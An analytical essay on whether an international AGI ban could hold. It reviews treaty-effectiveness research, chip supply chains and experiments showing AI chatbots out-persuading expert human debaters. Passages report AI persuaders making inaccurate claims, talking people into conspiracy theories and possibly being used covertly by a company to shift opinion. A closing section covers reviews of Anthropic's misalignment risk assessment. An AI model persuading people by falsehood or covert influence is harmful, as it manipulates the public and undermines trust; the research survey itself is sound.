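It is easy to pick historical cases that suit an argument. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to measure how well treaties work in general. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects with numbers, 82 of which gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the team had ended up analysing 53.

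The original studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is roughly the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty, and pooled the results by field. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters wanted. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime issues and security had no significant effect in the intended direction.

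The studies linked some treaties to harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. That fits the Soviet case, in which foreign governments learned of the violation but had no penalty ready. This finding also favours the MIRI draft treaty, which has penalties, over a declaration that relies on openness. Smaller groups of negotiators also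 tended to produce more effective treaties, and Poirier mentioned groups of fewer than about five countries. A deal that starts with the United States and China would at least have that advantage.

Treaties also appeared to have larger effects when researchers measured those effects from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Hoffman and colleagues infer that treaties work mainly by changing what governments regard as normal, and less through legal obligations. If so, persuasion matters more than lawyers tend to think. But the same pattern could appear if a treaty's effects faded as attention moved elsewhere, which would be a problem for a halt that had to last for decades.

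We can't tell from these averages whether an AGI ban would hold. Researchers may have missed real effects, especially since they have studied few of the treaties well. A Z-statistic also grows with the amount of data, so the pooled results are better evidence of whether treaties had an effect than of how large it was. And it is hard to measure the success of a treaty meant to stop something from ever existing.

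Trade agreements are an exception in that they work even without formal enforcement, possibly because countries usually gain from joining them and can retaliate if a partner cheats. An AGI halt would cost its members money, so a sceptical government would see it as similar to the treaties that fail. A government convinced that AGI would kill its own citizens would see staying in as in its interest, as long as the others stayed in too. Persuasion could therefore make an agreement easier to keep as well as easier to sign.

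### How AI differs from the earlier cases

The world could survive a violation of most of these bans. He Jiankui edited three embryos that became children, and the foam makers who used banned CFCs slightly set back the ozone layer's recovery. Four more countries built nuclear bombs but haven't used them in war. Even the Soviet germ weapons could have killed millions only if somebody had ordered an attack or there had been a serious accident. If Yudkowsky is right, building and running a misaligned AGI would be enough to kill that many, without anyone ordering an attack. The closest parallel is a virus that escapes from a gain-of-function laboratory and starts a pandemic, and governments have done less to ban gain-of-function research than any of the other technologies.

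AI is also worth far more money than most of the things people have agreed to give up. Landmines and germ weapons have almost no commercial value. CFCs did, but industry could switch to other chemicals, and some manufacturers still broke the ban to make foam a little more cheaply. People who expect AGI to cure diseases and do most of the world's work see no obvious substitute for it. The best substitute may be existing AI, which the MIRI draft would let people keep using.

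Copying makes AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. A country that steals a bomb design still has to produce uranium or plutonium for each bomb, while someone who steals a trained model can copy it almost for free and needs only enough chips to run it. Governments also have little practice in restricting research done entirely on computers. The American policy of July 2026 doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern.

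The chip supply chain is the strongest reason to expect an AGI ban to do better than the Biological Weapons Convention. A germ weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine factory and can grow what it needs. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which very few companies can make, and a power supply that is difficult to hide. Chips resemble enriched uranium in this respect, but millions of them are already in ordinary commercial use, so finding them isn't enough to show that someone is breaking the ban.

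The comparison with uranium would also become less accurate over time, because the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability shrinks every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. An AGI ban might therefore start with something like the advantages nuclear inspectors have and end up with the problems of the Biological Weapons Convention, unless governments also slowed the research that makes small clusters more powerful.

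## What experiments show about AI's power to change minds

Believing in the danger could help governments keep to an AGI halt, but nobody seems to have tested whether an AI can convince a government of anything. Researchers have instead run easier experiments, measuring how far AI shifts the opinions of ordinary people who agreed to exchange typed messages with it for about ten minutes.

### AI against expert persuaders

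The toughest test is probably the series of four experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran the experiments, which Clark described in *Import AI*, between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants held 18,978 conversations in all.

In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the stranger was a human or an AI. The AIs were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

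The human persuaders had a good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win £1,000. One group had been selected through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

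| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

These are points on a scale of agreement, so a shift of 13 doesn't mean that 13% of people changed sides. But among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans. None of the 275 individual humans in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

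The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could chat with it, read its instructions, and look up what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts but improved by only about one point, which could have been chance.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Normally it began replying almost instantly and wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With the limits in place, the estimated difference between them was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

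Speed seems to matter because it lets the AI make more claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. This is a correlation among few groups, but it fits what happened when the AI was restricted.

In these experiments, AI beat world champions largely by writing faster. Speed is decisive in a 14-minute chat, but an ambassador who wants to convince a president can spend a month on a briefing paper and get ten colleagues to help. The experiments also stopped the humans from pasting in prepared text. AI's advantage might be much smaller where governments would decide on a halt.

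### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A model trained with ten times as much computing power shifted opinions by about 1.6 points more.

How developers trained a model after its initial training could matter more than its size. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. The team also trained a model to predict which reply would do most to change a person's mind, and used it to choose among at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. This raised Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Because Llama 3.1 8B is small and its weights are open, almost anyone could have a capable persuader.

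Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Telling the AI to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, and so did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens sympathetically.

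This bears on Yudkowsky's objection that a persuasive AI has to model human psychology in great detail. In chats of this kind, an AI doesn't seem to need a detailed model of the person it is talking to, though an AI advising a president might still need one.

Fact-checks rated 81% of the AIs' claims as accurate overall, but the newer version of GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to rely on information. They also estimated that an AI combining all the most effective methods would shift opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who began by disagreeing, but nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

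Inaccuracy doesn't seem to make an AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more convincing. An honest AI might therefore persuade people about as well as a dishonest one, which would help anyone who wants to use AI to tell the public the truth about AGI. But Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied. They also cite research in which AI talked people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. If an AI can argue either side this successfully, it fails the test that it should persuade people only because it is right.

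It is unclear how much more persuasive AI can become. If each tenfold increase in computing power kept adding 1.6 points, a model trained with a million times as much would shift opinions by about ten points more than today's. In an online discussion, one sceptic argued that skill can improve persuasion only so much, because people resist it and social life is unpredictable. The sceptic said salespeople succeed mainly by finding the right customers and making many attempts. Others replied that an AI could read everything a person had ever written and adapt to it. The small gain from tailoring is some evidence against this reply, but in those experiments the AI had little information about people beyond their demographic details, their politics and a short explanation of their views.

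### Votes, signatures and money

Opinions about candidates are harder to shift than opinions about policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues had an AI argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in conversations with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election. Support for the AI's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, a small effect, though political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. When the same team tested the AI on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than ten points. Voters might be just as easy to persuade about a referendum on banning AGI at first, because few have firm views on it, but harder to persuade once the parties had taken sides, as in a presidential race.

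AI can also persuade people to act, at least when the action is easy. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), participants talked with an AI about a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, and could then sign it with their name and email address. The conversation made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

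The AIs that changed people's opinions most differed from those that collected the most petition signatures. Giving people information was the best way to change their minds but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while most of the additional signatures came from people who had.

That second result may be more useful to campaigners. An AI might achieve more by getting people who already dislike the idea of superintelligence to write to their representatives than by winning over opponents. But signing takes little effort, so the result doesn't show that an AI could get people to change their vote.

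In the last experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants received a £1 bonus and talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser whose firm had spent years raising money for Save the Children. People gave the charity about 21 pence more than the control group after talking to the AI, and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

### How long the effects last

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI then responded to those reasons in a conversation of about eight minutes. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later.

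Political opinions have reverted much faster. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments gave new ratings. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

| What the AI tried to change | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
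|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory (Costello and colleagues) | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Political opinions (*The Levers of Political Persuasion*) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Choice of candidate (Lin and colleagues) | 1 month | About a third |
| Political opinions (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Donations to charity (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) | 4.5 months | None detectable |

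The petition experiments measured only what people did straight after the conversation.

Conspiracy theories may differ from political arguments because they depend on specific claims of fact. Someone who has seen those claims refuted may never hear a good reply to the refutation, whereas people keep hearing both sides of a political argument. The belief that AGI is dangerous resembles both. It depends partly on facts about how AI systems behave, but a rich industry would keep replying to arguments for a halt.

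A five-point shift in opinion could decide a close referendum even if it faded within months. If the referendum set up inspections and chip registers, those would remain after most voters had returned to their old opinions. But a halt lasting decades would need continuing support, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would provide it. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

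### Reaching people who haven't volunteered

Nearly all of these participants were paid, and researchers doubt that many people would otherwise spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen et al., 2025) compared chatbots with videos of people arguing about issues such as the minimum wage. It found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, and that the main difficulty was getting people to engage with them.

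Suppose a campaign contacts 100 million voters and 2% of them have a full conversation. If those two million people shift by 13 points, the average for the whole electorate moves by about a quarter of a point. After ten months, at the rate of decay that Hackenburg and colleagues found, the shift would be less than 0.04 points. A company whose chatbot already talks to a large share of the population every week could move the average much more easily, though using the chatbot this way would cause a scandal if anyone found out.

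Participants in these experiments also heard from only one persuader at a time. In a real campaign, the effects of two equally persuasive AIs on opposite sides might largely cancel out. If the side with the better case still gained something, honest advocates would have reason for hope, but the experiments don't show whether it would.

Suspicion may not do much to protect people from AI persuasion. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it succeeded anyway. Other researchers have found that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. But explicit warnings appear to help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people who read a short warning before the conversation were influenced less by the AI than people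 who didn't. Officials would presumably get stronger warnings before consulting an AI about a treaty, especially if the AI was built in a rival country.

### AI that argues about AI risk

There seems to be no published controlled trial in which an AI tries to convince people that AGI is dangerous, but someone has built a chatbot for this purpose. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a post on LessWrong, describes how the chatbot's developer explained the danger to people ranging from Uber drivers to the staff of members of parliament, and learned to work out from their questions what each person was missing. The chatbot tries to do the same. It asks users their age, their profession and why they think AI won't kill everyone. The developer judged about a third of its answers to be basically perfect, but this measures the quality of the arguments, not whether anyone changed their mind.

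Comments were mixed. One user complained that a short question got a wall of text in reply. Another had told the chatbot that building AGI was like playing Russian roulette with five chambers loaded, and that people should stop. The chatbot kept trying to convince this user that all six were loaded. A politician who already supported a halt might find this annoying.

One commenter had tested articles and videos about AI risk by asking people, before and after, to list the three most likely causes of human extinction. Typically, between 30% and 65% of them added AI to the list or moved it higher. The commenter suggested testing the chatbot the same way on about 300 people, and the developer was interested. Another commenter asked whether chatbots are just as good at convincing people that AI is safe. The comparison matters because if a chatbot were equally persuasive with both messages, its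 success would be little evidence of how strong the case for danger is.

Humans have had some success changing minds about existential risk from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, where a talk on the risk was followed by a conversation that presented two sides. The median estimate of the risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and the estimates of people who knew less about the subject changed more. But the audience had chosen to attend and was already unusually worried before the event.

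### Evidence about policymakers

Trials of AI advice on policymakers are also hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory studies of how people use recommendations. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs, each recorded before and after a participant saw an AI's recommendation. Participants did not know how the AI had arrived at it. People who were already very confident hardly changed their beliefs when the AI agreed with them, but they changed them a good deal when it disagreed, and by more than people who had been unsure.

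If leaders behave the same way, an AI adviser might have the most influence on a president who was certain that AGI was safe. But laboratory participants have no party, donors or public record to defend. A president who had promised to win the AI race would have to explain to voters why she had changed her mind.

Researchers may never get good evidence about leaders, because there are so few of them. Suppose researchers recruited 100 senior officials and had half of them talk to an AI about a treaty. If the officials' opinions varied about as much as most people's, with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves would be about ten points. The researchers might not detect an effect as large as the one the coached debaters had on the public. It would be easier to run trials with legislative aides, who number in the thousands and write much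 of what legislators read.

### Whether persuasive AI has to be dangerous

AI systems can already persuade people better than experts can, at least by text, and independent reviewers consider these systems unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that as of July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of its safeguards and alignment training.

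Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the best persuader in the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, which were over by the middle of May. So an AI can out-argue champion debaters and still lack the other abilities it would need to do great harm. This counts against the view that superhuman persuasion is dangerous by itself. It also fits the finding that AI's advantage comes from producing information quickly, which takes much less cunning than planning to escape human control.

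The reassurance is limited. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and covered only one company's models.

Moving volunteers by 13 points for an afternoon, and by two points after ten months, falls far short of persuading two rival governments to give up a technology they think will make them rich and powerful. An AI that could do that might be persuasive enough to be dangerous.

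If current models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, more capable models will be less safe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Persuasiveness has so far increased only slowly with computing power, so an AI might become dangerous through its skill at research well before it could talk a government into a halt.
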